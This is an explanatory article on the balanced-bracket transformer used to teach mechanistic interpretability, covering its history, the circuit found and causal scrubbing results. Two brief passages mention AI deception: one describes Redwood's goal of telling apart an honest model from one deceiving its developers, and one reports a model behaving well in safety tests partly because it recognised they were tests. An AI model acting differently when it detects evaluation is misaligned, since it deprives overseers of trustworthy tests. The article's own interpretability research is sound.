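# Practising interpretability on models with known answers: the balanced-bracket transformer

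## The exercise, its history and what is known in advance

The balanced-bracket exercise is a practice problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, trained a small network to label strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The correct rule can be written in a few lines of code. The student gets the trained network, which consists of tens of thousands of learned numbers, and has to work out how it arrives at its labels.

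A string of brackets can be checked with a count that starts at zero and, reading from left to right, goes up by one for every opening bracket and down by one for every closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and finishes at zero. For example, `(())()` is balanced. `(()` fails because the count finishes at one, and `())(` fails because the count falls to minus one at the third bracket, even though it finishes at zero.

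Training did not require the network, the "bracket classifier", to work this way. It adjusted the network's numbers until the outputs matched the labels on 100,000 example strings, and any other computation with the same outputs would have scored just as well. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, took an interest in brackets because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It hoped that mature interpretability would one day tell apart two AI systems that behave identically on all their training data, where one behaves well for the right reasons and the other is deceiving its developers. The bracket classifier is a small, harmless version of that problem, in which the answers are right and the task is to find out how the network reaches them.

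### The parts of a transformer

The bracket classifier is a tiny version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a string of up to 40 brackets. Each bracket is a token, the unit in which a transformer reads, and extra tokens mark the start and end of the string. At every position the network keeps a vector of 56 numbers, which at first encodes only the token and its position. Each later step adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because no step overwrites the stream, a researcher can work out how much each one contributed to the final vector.

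Attention heads move information between positions. For each position q, a head computes positive weights a(q,k), summing to one, that determine how much each position k in the string contributes. It then adds the weighted average Σ a(q,k)·W·x(k) to the stream at q, where x(k) is the vector the head reads at position k and W is a fixed matrix, learned in training, that determines what information the head moves. In most language models a head can't read from later positions, but in this one it can read in both directions. The classifier has three layers with two heads in each, and researchers number both from zero, so head 2.0 is the first head of the last layer.

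After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Zeroing the negatives makes the MLP non-linear, so it can draw sharp distinctions that no weighted sum can, such as the one between a count of exactly zero and any other count. A good practice task has to require both the heads and the MLPs. As *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) points out, a single matrix multiplication can solve a purely linear task, so a transformer trained on one would give the student little to find.

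Before a head or an MLP reads the stream, layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This makes training more stable, but it complicates the student's work because the division makes each component's effect depend on what all the others have written to the stream.

The network's answer is read from position 0, the start token, so this position must gather the relevant information from the rest of the string. A final matrix turns the vector at that position into two logits, which are raw scores for "balanced" and "unbalanced". If the first exceeds the second by d, the network's probability for "balanced" is 1/(1 + e^−d). Training minimises the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The network classifies 99.99% of randomly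 generated strings correctly, with an average loss of 0.0003.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is what people know for certain about a model before they study it. The phrase covers different things, and much confusion about practice models comes from treating them as the same.

Everyone knows the task rule for the bracket classifier. In other exercises, only the person who sets the problem knows the labelling function, the program that produced the training labels. In Stephen Casper's two 2023 challenges, for example, the solver receives a trained network and has to recover the program. Even the setter is certain only about how the labels were produced, because the network may have learned something that merely resembles the program. Researchers have also built known circuits into models, where a circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour.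 These are the only models for which an instructor can mark an account of the mechanism directly against the answer.

A student who knows the task rule still does not know which procedure the network uses, because several procedures are correct. For example, one can count from the right instead of the left, or delete adjacent pairs `()` until none remain and check whether the string is empty. Some incorrect procedures also do well. A network that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets would accept every balanced string and reject about 88% of the unbalanced strings of length 40, because only about 12% of those have equal counts. The real classifier is too accurate on random strings to be only comparing counts, but accuracy cannot distinguish between the correct procedures.

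Modular addition is a more dramatic example. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. The rule is simple, but the network learned a method Nanda had not expected. It turned the numbers into waves of certain frequencies, combined them with trigonometric identities and converted the result back. Smaller models are still difficult to understand. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, has published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the team believes it more or less fully understands networks of up to 32 parameters.

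The task rule gives the student quantities to look for, such as a running count, and an unlimited supply of test strings with known correct labels. The student can construct strings that break the rule in one chosen way and see which components' activations change. This is seldom possible with ordinary language models, because nobody can write down the rule for a good next word.

### From Redwood to ARENA

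Researchers at Redwood Research first analysed the classifier in unpublished work. In the same period, Redwood was running MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp for people interested in AI alignment, held in January and August 2022. The first run had 28 participants, who programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment* promised more systematic teaching on transformer interpretability in August, because staff had spent the months in between researching it. It also explained that students implement many small things from a prepared curriculum, so that they find out quickly when they are wrong. The bracket exercise fits that description well, but Redwood's public descriptions of MLAB do not mention it, so it is uncertain whether MLAB students worked on it.

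REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, is better documented. Redwood Research announced it in October 2022 and planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley and pay them to work in parallel on explaining the behaviours of language models, mostly GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. The first week was for training. Participants would learn the software on Monday and study induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday they would replicate some of Redwood's results on the bracket classifier, and on Friday some results on how GPT-2-small picks the right name to complete a sentence.

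Thursday's results came from causal scrubbing, Redwood's test of whether an explanation of a network is accurate. Redwood planned to require the test for all serious research in the programme because it thought that many newcomers working in parallel needed a common standard of evidence. The bracket classifier was partly a way for participants to learn that standard before applying it to harder models. REMIX ran that winter, and Redwood continued to list the bracket work among the examples for participants to follow.

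The exercise reached more people through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a course founded by Callum McDougall and taught in London. Its second run was in May and June 2023. In their report on that run, O'Rourke and McDougall traced the curriculum to MLAB, to a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and to feedback from ARENA's first run. ARENA puts its materials online for free, and many more people study them alone than attend in person.

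The bracket classifier was still part of the ARENA curriculum in August 2026. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists it among the twelve exercise sets of the interpretability chapter, along with sets on modular addition, a network trained on the board game Othello, and how networks pack many features into few dimensions. But it is no longer central to the course. The newest sets deal with larger models and misaligned behaviour, and ARENA's code repository at the time described everything in the chapter after the first two sets as optional.

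ARENA also began a monthly series of similar algorithmic problems, in which the solver is given a small trained network and has to work out its algorithm. In 2026 the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, was running a series modelled on it, called *Mech Interp Puzzles*. One puzzle uses a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another uses a network that finds the largest number in a list. Each comes with the network's weights and a starter notebook. In these puzzles too, the solver knows what task the network performs but not how it performs it. The lab paused the series for the summer and said it would return in September 2026.

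### Good practice, doubtful research

Nanda made the general case for such problems around the time of REMIX, in advice to newcomers. An algorithmic model does only one task, whereas a language model has to learn everything about language at once. The researcher knows the data and the best possible solution exactly, and the models are small enough to train and retrain at will. This makes them good for building intuition as a beginner and for checking the tools themselves, since a method for validating explanations is much easier to judge on a problem whose answer people already understand. But Nanda added that he found algorithmic problems less exciting as research than some other kinds of open problem on his list. He made an exception for toy models designed to isolate a puzzling phenomenon seen in larger networks.

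Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a related worry in the REMIX announcement. Redwood had picked behaviours that looked easy to explain, which Shlegeris called "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is. When Redwood tried to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found many small effects and no tidy mechanism. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than a simple algorithm. If so, a student who has only studied the bracket model will come away with the wrong expectations about language models.

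Nanda has since given up near-complete reverse engineering as the goal, and discusses two examples in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in safety tests, in part because it detected that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its internal activations on test-like and realistic prompts and subtracted it, so they could run their tests on a model that no longer seemed to detect them. Elaborate reverse engineering contributed nothing to this. The other is his team's own year of work with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into readable features. The team learned little while it tried to improve the technique's scores, and much more once it asked what the technique could do on concrete tasks.

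This removes one reason for the bracket exercise, that it is a first step towards fully reverse-engineering large models, but another reason remains. Nanda wants objective tasks because researchers fool themselves very easily, and he asks for findings that are both true and useful. Working on a model with a known task rule can teach students a good deal about whether a finding is true, because they can see an appealing explanation fail, but almost nothing about whether it is useful.

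### Evidence that the practice trains researchers

Most of the evidence comes from ARENA's surveys of its own participants. After the 2023 run, the material on transformers and interpretability had the best reviews, with a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. In the eighth run, in May and June 2026, ARENA asked its 26 participants to rate themselves before the first day and again on the last. Average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 out of 10. Confidence in identifying circuits, the skill closest to the bracket exercise, rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

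These changes are large, and the participants very likely learned something in five weeks of full-time work. But the ratings measure confidence, there was no comparison group, and the cohort was selected from 571 applicants. At the end, ARENA asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. If they were right, part of their gain only corrects a first rating that was too low. On average, participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. One doubted that speed was the main benefit, and credited the course with the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

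None of this isolates the effect of the bracket exercise. ARENA's account of the 2026 interpretability week does not list it among the topics, so it may not have contributed to the reported gains. Accounts by individual learners are only a little more direct. Kaieda, who worked alone and went from the introductory sets to a different toy model, reports getting stuck mostly on array shapes and seldom on the mathematics. In *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the sign of the output?*, a learner applies the analysis from ARENA's modular-addition notebook to a new network trained to subtract. The exercises are meant to teach this kind of transfer, but people who try it and give up rarely write about it.

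The way people do the exercises is also changing. Kaieda worked through them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and McDougall now leans towards advising students to speed through the material with a language model and complete by hand only the parts that seem worth it. Self-ratings collected before this change may be weak evidence of what students learn now.

In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed scoring students on open-ended exercises because they wanted a better measure than self-report. Three years later, the course's evaluation still relies mainly on surveys. It would be more informative to give students an unfamiliar network before and after the course and mark their explanations against a known answer. The instructor would need to know the network's circuit, not only the rule for its task.

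## Finding how the bracket classifier works

Redwood worked out most of a circuit for the bracket classifier, and ARENA's exercise takes students through the better-understood half of it. Students start from the network's output and work backwards, looking at each stage for the component that supplied the information, until they reach an attention head that reads the brackets themselves.

### The network and its training data

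The MLP in each of the classifier's three layers has 56 neurons. The network outputs its classification at the start token, which is at position 0, and the first bracket is at position 1. An end token follows the last bracket, and padding brings every input to 42 tokens. The attention heads ignore the padding.

About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length. Only about 0.6% of random 40-bracket strings are balanced, so Redwood added balanced ones until they made up about 26%. The rest of the training strings were special cases, such as the empty string and strings of odd length, and tricky strings that other models had misclassified. The network is almost perfect on random strings but performs poorly on the tricky ones, which Redwood left out of its analysis.

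A network that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets would have made many mistakes in training, because many of the random strings have equal counts but the wrong order. *Patterning* (2026) uses training data without such strings, so a network can get a perfect training score whether it checks the order or only compares the counts. The researcher has to test it on wrongly ordered strings to find out which rule it learned.

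The network that ARENA gives its students is very probably Redwood's own. It has the same architecture, and heads 0.0, 2.0 and 2.1 do the same jobs. A newly trained network could easily have learned a different algorithm, or the same one with the heads in a layer in a different order, since that order is arbitrary.

### Two tests, read from the right

A programmer would normally check a string from left to right, using the running count described earlier. The classifier's circuit works from the right, which Redwood attributed to the answer being at the left end. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes many small transformers that were trained on nearly the same task but could not work this way. They gave their answer at the end token, and their heads could not read from later positions, so each head could count only the brackets to its left.

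For a string of n brackets, the open proportion p(i) is the number of opening brackets from position i to the end, divided by n − i + 1, the number of all brackets in that stretch. The circuit uses it in two tests:

- The equal-count test passes if p(1) = 1/2.
- The horizon test passes if p(i) ≤ 1/2 at every position i.

A proportion above one half fails the horizon test, because some opening bracket in that stretch has no later closing bracket to match it. At one point Redwood's write-up reverses this and gives a proportion below one half as the failure. That must be a slip, since `(())` is balanced and its last two brackets have an open proportion of zero.

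The two tests together are equivalent to the left-to-right rule. If the whole string has as many opening as closing brackets, the surplus of closing brackets from position i onwards equals the surplus of opening brackets before it, which is the running count after i − 1 brackets. So p(i) exceeds one half exactly when that count is negative. If the totals are unequal, the two scans can place the error at different positions, but the string has already failed the equal-count test.

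| String | Open proportion at each position | Equal-count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| `())` | 1/3, 0, 0 | fail | pass |
| `())(` | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |
| `)(` | 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |

The two scans can find different faults in the same string. In `())`, the count from the left drops to minus one at the third bracket, but from the right the only fault is the unequal total. The string `)(` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but fails the horizon test at position 2. It also starts with a closing bracket, which no balanced string can do, and the network detects this separately.

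### Which heads push the answer

The student's first tool is direct logit attribution. The final vector at position 0, x, is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of six heads and three MLPs. Let w be the final matrix's row for "unbalanced" minus its row for "balanced". Without the final layer norm, the "unbalanced" logit minus the "balanced" logit would be w·x plus a constant. Since x is a sum, each component's share of w·x is w·(its output). A large positive share means that the component pushed the answer directly towards "unbalanced".

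Layer norm breaks this sum, so students replace layer norm with a linear approximation, which in effect treats the standard deviation it divides by as fixed. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an unofficial companion to the course, this simplification can hide real routes and exaggerate minor ones. Redwood avoided the approximation by taking one head's output on a given string, combining it with everything else in the stream from randomly chosen strings, and running the real layer norm and final matrix on the result. Linear approximations gave similar results, so they probably do little harm at this step.

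arena-in-12-weeks plots the shares for heads 2.0 and 2.1 on 3,604 strings. Head 2.0 provides most of the push towards "unbalanced" for strings with unequal counts, and head 2.1 provides most of it for strings that fail the horizon test. Both heads contribute when a string fails both tests. The plot colours strings by the handwritten tests, which nobody fitted to the network, so the separation is good evidence that the network computes something close to them.

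But direct logit attribution only measures what a component writes to the final position. A first-layer head could be essential and still have a share near zero because it affects the output through later components. The method also leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot establish that a component is necessary. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) combines attribution with interventions to study how a much larger model chooses the right closing bracket. One intervention, path patching, replaces a component's output only on the path to one later component, so it can reveal indirect routes. The researchers assigned roles to 26 components, some of which keep a record of the open brackets and their types. Removing this record reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same dimension left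 it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The bracket classifier does not need such a record because it has only one type of bracket.

### Tracing the count to head 0.0

Head 2.0 takes its information mainly from position 1, the first bracket. The student can see this in its attention weights, which show where a head reads from but not what it moves. Attention weights alone are also a poor guide to the algorithm. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that near-uniform attention is enough to handle bracket languages, and that networks that do well on these languages do not typically have the attention patterns one would expect if they kept a stack (a list of open brackets).

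The student can use head 2.0's fixed matrix W to find out what the head moves. If a component writes a vector v at position 1, and head 2.0 puts all its attention there, the head adds Wv at position 0. The effect on the answer is w·(Wv), which equals (Wᵀw)·v. So Wᵀw is the direction at position 1 that counts as evidence for "unbalanced", and the student can repeat the attribution there with Wᵀw in place of w. This requires a second linear approximation, for the layer norm before the head.

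The next components to examine are the MLPs in layers 0 and 1. Plots show that their neurons' activations vary with the string's total count, but this correlation doesn't prove that the network needs those neurons. An MLP processes each position separately, so the layer 0 MLP can use information about the rest of the string only after an attention head in the same layer, head 0.0, has moved it to position 1.

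Head 0.0 is the easiest part of the network to analyse because its input contains only tokens and positions. Redwood found that when the head gathers information for an opening bracket, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that bracket and everything after it, regardless of whether the other brackets are open or closed. If m brackets remain, each gets a weight of about 1/m.

The head writes a vector **o** for each opening bracket it reads and a vector **c** for each closing one. Each vector is nearly the same wherever the bracket stands. For each type of bracket, the vectors at individual positions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 with their average across positions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.) The cosine similarity between **o** and **c** is −0.995, so they point in almost exactly opposite directions.

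A share p of the attention falls on opening brackets and 1 − p on closing ones, so the head's output is

p**o** + (1 − p)**c**.

If **c** is about −**o**, this becomes

p**o** − (1 − p)**o** = (2p − 1)**o**.

The head therefore stores the open proportion as a signed length along a single direction. This derivation leaves out the small effect of attention to the start and end tokens. It also assumes that the two vectors are equally long, although cosine similarity does not measure length. If their lengths differed, so that **c** = −r**o** for some positive r other than 1, the output would be ((1 + r)p − r)**o**. This is still a straight-line function of p, so later layers could recover the proportion just as well.

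For `(())`, the signal 2p − 1 is 0, −1/3, −1 and −1 at positions 1 to 4. For `())` it is −1/3, −1 and −1, and the nonzero first value shows that the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ. For `())(` it is 0, −1/3, 0 and 1, and for `)(` it is 0 and 1. These last two strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their first value is 0, but their final value is positive because the last opening bracket has nothing after it to close it.

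The formula is less well supported at closing brackets, where Redwood did not show that the head's attention ignores the types of the other brackets. This gap matters less because, when the string is read from the right, the open proportion can rise above one half only at an opening bracket. Every string that fails the horizon test therefore fails it at one or more opening brackets.

### From a proportion to a yes or no

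The signal 2p − 1 equals the surplus of opening brackets divided by the length of the stretch, so the same surplus gives a weaker signal in a longer stretch. A surplus of two gives 0.5 when there are three opening brackets and one closing bracket, but only 0.05 when there are 21 opening and 19 closing brackets. The network has to treat 0.05 as a definite failure and 0 as a pass.

The MLPs do this. They can produce a sharp step because they set negative values to zero. If s is the signal, two neurons could compute max(0, 20s) − max(0, 20s − 1), which is 0 when s is zero or negative and 1 when s is at least 0.05. Two more neurons could detect a surplus of closing brackets in the same way, using −s, and together the four would carry out the equal-count test on strings of even length. The horizon test needs only a steeper version of the first pair, since a surplus of closing brackets is harmless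 there. The trained MLPs need not use these exact formulas, but they do something similar. They produce the result of the equal-count test at position 1, and at every position they produce the result of the horizon test for that position.

Head 2.0 then copies the first result to position 0. Head 2.1 has to combine up to 40 results, and a single failure would barely change a plain average. But a head can give each position a score that depends on what the position contains, and its attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If one failing position scores 6 points more than each of the 39 others, it gets 91% of the attention instead of 2.5%. Redwood found that head 2.1 does concentrate on failing positions and writes evidence for "unbalanced" when there is one.

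Head 0.0 also gives some attention to earlier brackets. If their share at position i is b, the head computes b times their open proportion plus (1 − b) times p(i). Redwood found that b is always smaller than (i − 1)/n, the share that the earlier brackets would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the whole string. With exactly that share, the head would compute the open proportion of the whole string, which is one half if the counts are equal. A smaller b moves the result from one half towards p(i), so on strings with equal counts the result exceeds one half exactly when p(i) does.

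On other strings, head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets can hide a failure from head 2.1. In `)))))(` the last bracket has an open proportion of 1, but if 60% of the attention there went to the five closing brackets, head 0.0 would register only 0.4 and head 2.1 would detect no failure. This would explain why Redwood found strings that fail both tests and yet look balanced in head 2.1's output. The model still classifies these strings correctly because head 2.0 detects the unequal count.

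Averaging also suggests where the network should be weakest. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. That circuit also averages over the preceding text instead of keeping a count, so the researchers predicted that an unmatched opening bracket earlier in the text would cause an error. When they put one in a code comment, the model closed a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

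In the bracket classifier, the hardest strings should be long ones with a brief, early failure. On its own, `())(` gives a signal of 1 at its fourth bracket. With 36 balanced brackets after it, the string still fails only at that position, but the signal there is 1/37. If 5% of the attention leaks to the first three brackets, the signal falls below 0.01. arena-in-12-weeks lists adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the network fail, as bonus material for this optional ARENA exercise set. Strings of this kind would be a sensible place for a student to start.

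### Where the division of labour breaks down

The plot from arena-in-12-weeks leaves out every string that starts with a closing bracket, which makes the two heads look simpler than they are. Redwood included these strings and found that head 2.0 pushes towards "unbalanced" on them even when the counts are equal. On `)(` the signal at position 1 is zero, so an equal-count test alone would pass it. Head 2.0 is better described as detecting whether the string has equal counts and also starts with an opening bracket. Head 1.0 carries the same information to position 0, so head 2.0 is not the only route for it.

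The extra check is redundant in principle, since any string that starts with a closing bracket fails one of the two main tests anyway. It may still be useful because head 0.0's tally is least certain to be accurate for a closing bracket at position 1, and the check lets the network reject such a string without relying on the tally.

Head 2.0 overlaps with head 2.1 as well. Among strings that failed only the horizon test, it pushed about half towards "unbalanced". Redwood describes these strings as starting with an opening bracket. If that is right, head 2.0 must get information about the failure from something other than its check on the first bracket. Redwood had some initial evidence that head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and writes the result to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. If the description is wrong, the first-bracket check could produce a figure like this by itself,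 because 52.5% of random 40-bracket strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order start with a closing bracket.

Head 2.1 also has a source of its own, the residual stream at the end token, which carries some information about the last bracket. This is useful because no balanced string ends with an opening bracket. Redwood considered its own account of what head 2.1 reads especially vague. In arena-in-12-weeks, the core of ARENA's exercise ends once the student has traced the equal-count circuit.

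## Testing the explanation

Redwood found the circuit largely by studying plots and attention weights, but a wrong explanation can fit plots like these. It then tested the whole explanation with causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced this method and tried it on the bracket classifier in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The explanation's broad outline held up better than its details, but the scores are hard to interpret, so how well either did is open to dispute.

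### How causal scrubbing works

If an explanation is right about which fact a head passes on, replacing the head's output with its output on another string should not worsen the network's performance, as long as that fact is the same for both strings. Causal scrubbing makes many of these replacements at once and measures how much the network's performance drops.

In the simplest explanation of the bracket classifier, heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass on the result of the equal-count test, head 2.1 passes on the result of the horizon test, and nothing else that reaches the final layer matters. Take `())(` as the reference string. It passes the equal-count test, fails the horizon test and is unbalanced. The procedure is then:

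1. For head 1.0, draw a random string that also has equal counts, such as `(())`.
2. For head 2.0, draw another string with equal counts, such as `)()(`.
3. For head 2.1, draw a string that also fails the horizon test, such as `()((`.
4. For everything else, draw any string, such as `))()`.
5. Run the network on these four strings, take each part's output at position 0 from its own string, add the outputs up and apply the final layer norm and matrix.
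6. Compute the loss against the label of the reference string, "unbalanced".

The network never runs on `())(` itself. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "unbalanced", because head 2.1 still signals a horizon failure. Chan and colleagues ran this test for 2,000 reference strings and averaged the losses.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input. Many researchers instead set the activation to zero or to its average, but the network may never produce such values in normal use, and they could disrupt the network simply because they are unusual. Resampling uses only values that the network produces, and removes their connection to the string being tested.

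The score is

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − 0.0003) / 4.30.

The intact network has a loss of 0.0003, which rises to 4.30 when the labels are shuffled. The shuffled loss is so high because the network almost always gives one answer a probability close to 1. Its answers match 61% of the shuffled labels, so the loss on each mismatch averages about 11. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled loss as a baseline because they wanted to explain why the network gives the answers it does. Someone with no explanation could only treat those answers as unrelated to the strings, which amounts to shuffling.

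### Refining the explanation

The simplest explanation recovered 88% of the loss. The scrubbed network was biased towards answering "unbalanced", with a loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones. One reason is that a string like `)()(` could supply head 2.0's output for a balanced reference string, since both have equal counts of opening and closing brackets. But head 2.0 also reacts to a closing bracket at the start, so its output would push the network towards the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues changed the explanation so that heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass on whether the string has equal counts and starts with an opening bracket. The score rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced strings fell by half, to 0.65.

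The explanation had so far covered only what the heads write at position 0. The next version traced the information in heads 1.0 and 2.0 back to head 0.0 and to the embedding of the first bracket. To test it, the researcher first draws a string for head 2.0, then draws another for head 0.0, which must agree with the first string on the combined test, and a third for the embedding, which only has to start with the same bracket as the first. Everything else that head 2.0 reads comes from a random string. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so mistakes in it usually lower the score more. This version scored 88%. When Chan and colleagues also took head 0.0's output from a random string, the score fell to 84%, which is evidence that head 0.0 matters here, though the gap is small.

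They then split head 0.0's output into two parts, the value predicted from the open proportion, which lies along a single direction, and the remainder. Swapping the remainders freely between strings barely changed the score, so the later layers seem to use the predicted part.

The horizon test was harder to explain. Chan and colleagues took head 2.1's input at each position from a different string that had the same horizon test result at that position. The score dropped to 77%. Balanced strings, about 26% of the total, had a loss of 3.61 and accounted for 0.94 of the overall loss of 0.97. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, so one misleading input among 40 can change the answer. If each input had a 3% chance of being misleading, about 70% of 40-bracket strings would receive at least one.

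Some misleading inputs came from head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets. In `((((()`, the fifth bracket passes the horizon test because the last two brackets have an open proportion of one half. But if 10% of the attention goes to the four brackets before them, which are all open, the head computes a proportion of 0.55, which looks like a failure. Chan and colleagues replaced the open proportion with an adjusted version that allows for this attention, and the score rose to 84%. They also used the test to discover that the end token carries information about the last bracket, by replacing the input at one position at a time and studying the strings that did the most damage.

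The final explanation combined the account of head 0.0's signal with the adjusted horizon test. It scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22. This is close to the sum of the losses for its two halves (0.53 and 0.68), which suggests that small errors in separate parts of an explanation can add up. One likely source of error is the possible route through head 1.1, which the combined explanation treats as irrelevant.

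### Worse than a constant guess

A score of 72% sounds like most of an explanation. But consider a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the dataset. Its loss would be

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57,

which counts as 87% on Redwood's scale. The combined explanation does much worse than this.

| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
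|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts and first bracket, plus horizon test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Equal counts only, plus horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count traced to head 0.0, using the formula | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Count traced to head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| **Constant guess of 26%** | **0.57** | **87%** | **74%** |
| Head 2.1's input split by position, adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
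| Head 2.1's input split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Everything combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Only the 93% explanation clearly beats the constant guess. The next three beat it by 0.02 to 0.05, but the standard error of their losses is 0.04. Every explanation that splits up head 2.1's input does worse than the constant guess.

Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison, but they still considered the combined explanation meaningful. Scrubbing uses real activations from a very confident network, so the scrubbed network also makes confident predictions and incurs a high loss when they are wrong. The constant guess avoids such high losses because its probabilities are less extreme. The researchers expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to reflect how reliable they are would make it much better than the constant guess.

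Always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, while the network scrubbed under the combined explanation is right 82% of the time. Someone who used only the scrubbed network's yes-or-no answers, and gave each a confidence of 82%, would have a loss of 0.47. The explanation therefore captures something about individual strings, although the intact network is almost never wrong.

This defence doesn't establish how good a score of 72% is. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted not knowing what the numbers meant. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. In a later review, Shlegeris described negative results about interpretability as the work's main contribution and said they had helped convince Redwood to stop working on the subject.

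### High scores for the wrong reasons

The simplest explanation scored 88% despite being wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0, so a high score does not show that an explanation is right. The error became apparent only when a better explanation scored 93%. Adding a first-bracket check to the equal-count check changes the result only for strings that have equal counts and start with a closing bracket, which are about 6% of random 40-bracket strings. When a wrong feature agrees with the right one this often, most of the replacements it permits are harmless.

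In two other experiments, Chan and colleagues made the explanation that scored 77% more specific, and the score rose when it should not have. They divided head 2.1's input at each position into the outputs of the first-layer heads and the first two MLPs, which they considered relevant, and everything else, which they considered irrelevant. Taking the two parts from different strings raised the score to 81%. Also taking each of the three relevant outputs from its own string raised it to 84%.

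Chan and colleagues concluded that neither improvement was legitimate. An input taken whole from one string sometimes carries stray evidence for "unbalanced", and mixing pieces from several strings dilutes it. But an explanation that allows the pieces to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same one, which returns the score to 77%. They suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation permits.

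*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests of the method on small hand-built programs with known mechanisms. In one test, the more an explanation got wrong about the order in which a program added four digits, the higher the scrubbed loss. In another, a false explanation got a perfect score. The program added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The last number in the list was 1 or −1 at random, and the false explanation treated it as irrelevant. Scrubbing changed the error to 0 in a quarter of cases and to 4 in another quarter, so the average stayed at 2.

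This kind of cancellation is unlikely to have inflated the bracket scores, because it requires replacements that improve some answers, and a network with a loss of 0.0003 has almost no room to improve. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two mechanisms inside a single step if they always give the same result, and this limitation does apply to the bracket classifier. In Redwood's explanation, MLPs turn the open proportion into a yes or no, but the score would be the same whatever arrangement of neurons did this.

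ARENA's students do not practise any of this on the bracket classifier. McDougall, the course's founder, considered the method unsatisfying to implement because it requires carefully following an exact algorithm and contains few distinct ideas. The bracket classifier was the obvious model to use, but McDougall found Redwood's write-up very long and too dependent on the details of that one network. (McDougall's note says "causal tracing", a different method, but it refers to Redwood's bracket work, so McDougall almost certainly meant causal scrubbing.) These are sensible reasons not to teach the whole series of experiments, but the simplest experiment takes only four runs of the network for each reference string, and a student who has finished the exercise could reasonably attempt it.

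### How far the rule determines the mechanism

Even a perfect score would apply to only one trained network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, on strings that were either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every network classified at least 99% of new strings of this kind correctly. The paper then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each bracket in an invalid order. Some networks rejected most of these strings, and others accepted nearly all of them. A third group, all one-layer networks, used only the first bracket and got about 55% right. This is expected, because at a length of 20, the average in this data, 55% of such strings start with a closing bracket.

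Unlike Redwood's network, these networks saw no wrongly ordered strings in training. Some had heads whose attention separated the positions with a negative running count from the rest. These networks were more likely to reject wrongly ordered strings, so the attention patterns helped to predict behaviour on unseen data. Yet when the researchers made all attention uniform, some of these networks got better at rejecting the strings. Their attention patterns had been a sign of the correct rule but had not helped to carry it out. The researchers made attention uniform in every head at once, so they could not isolate the effect of any one head.

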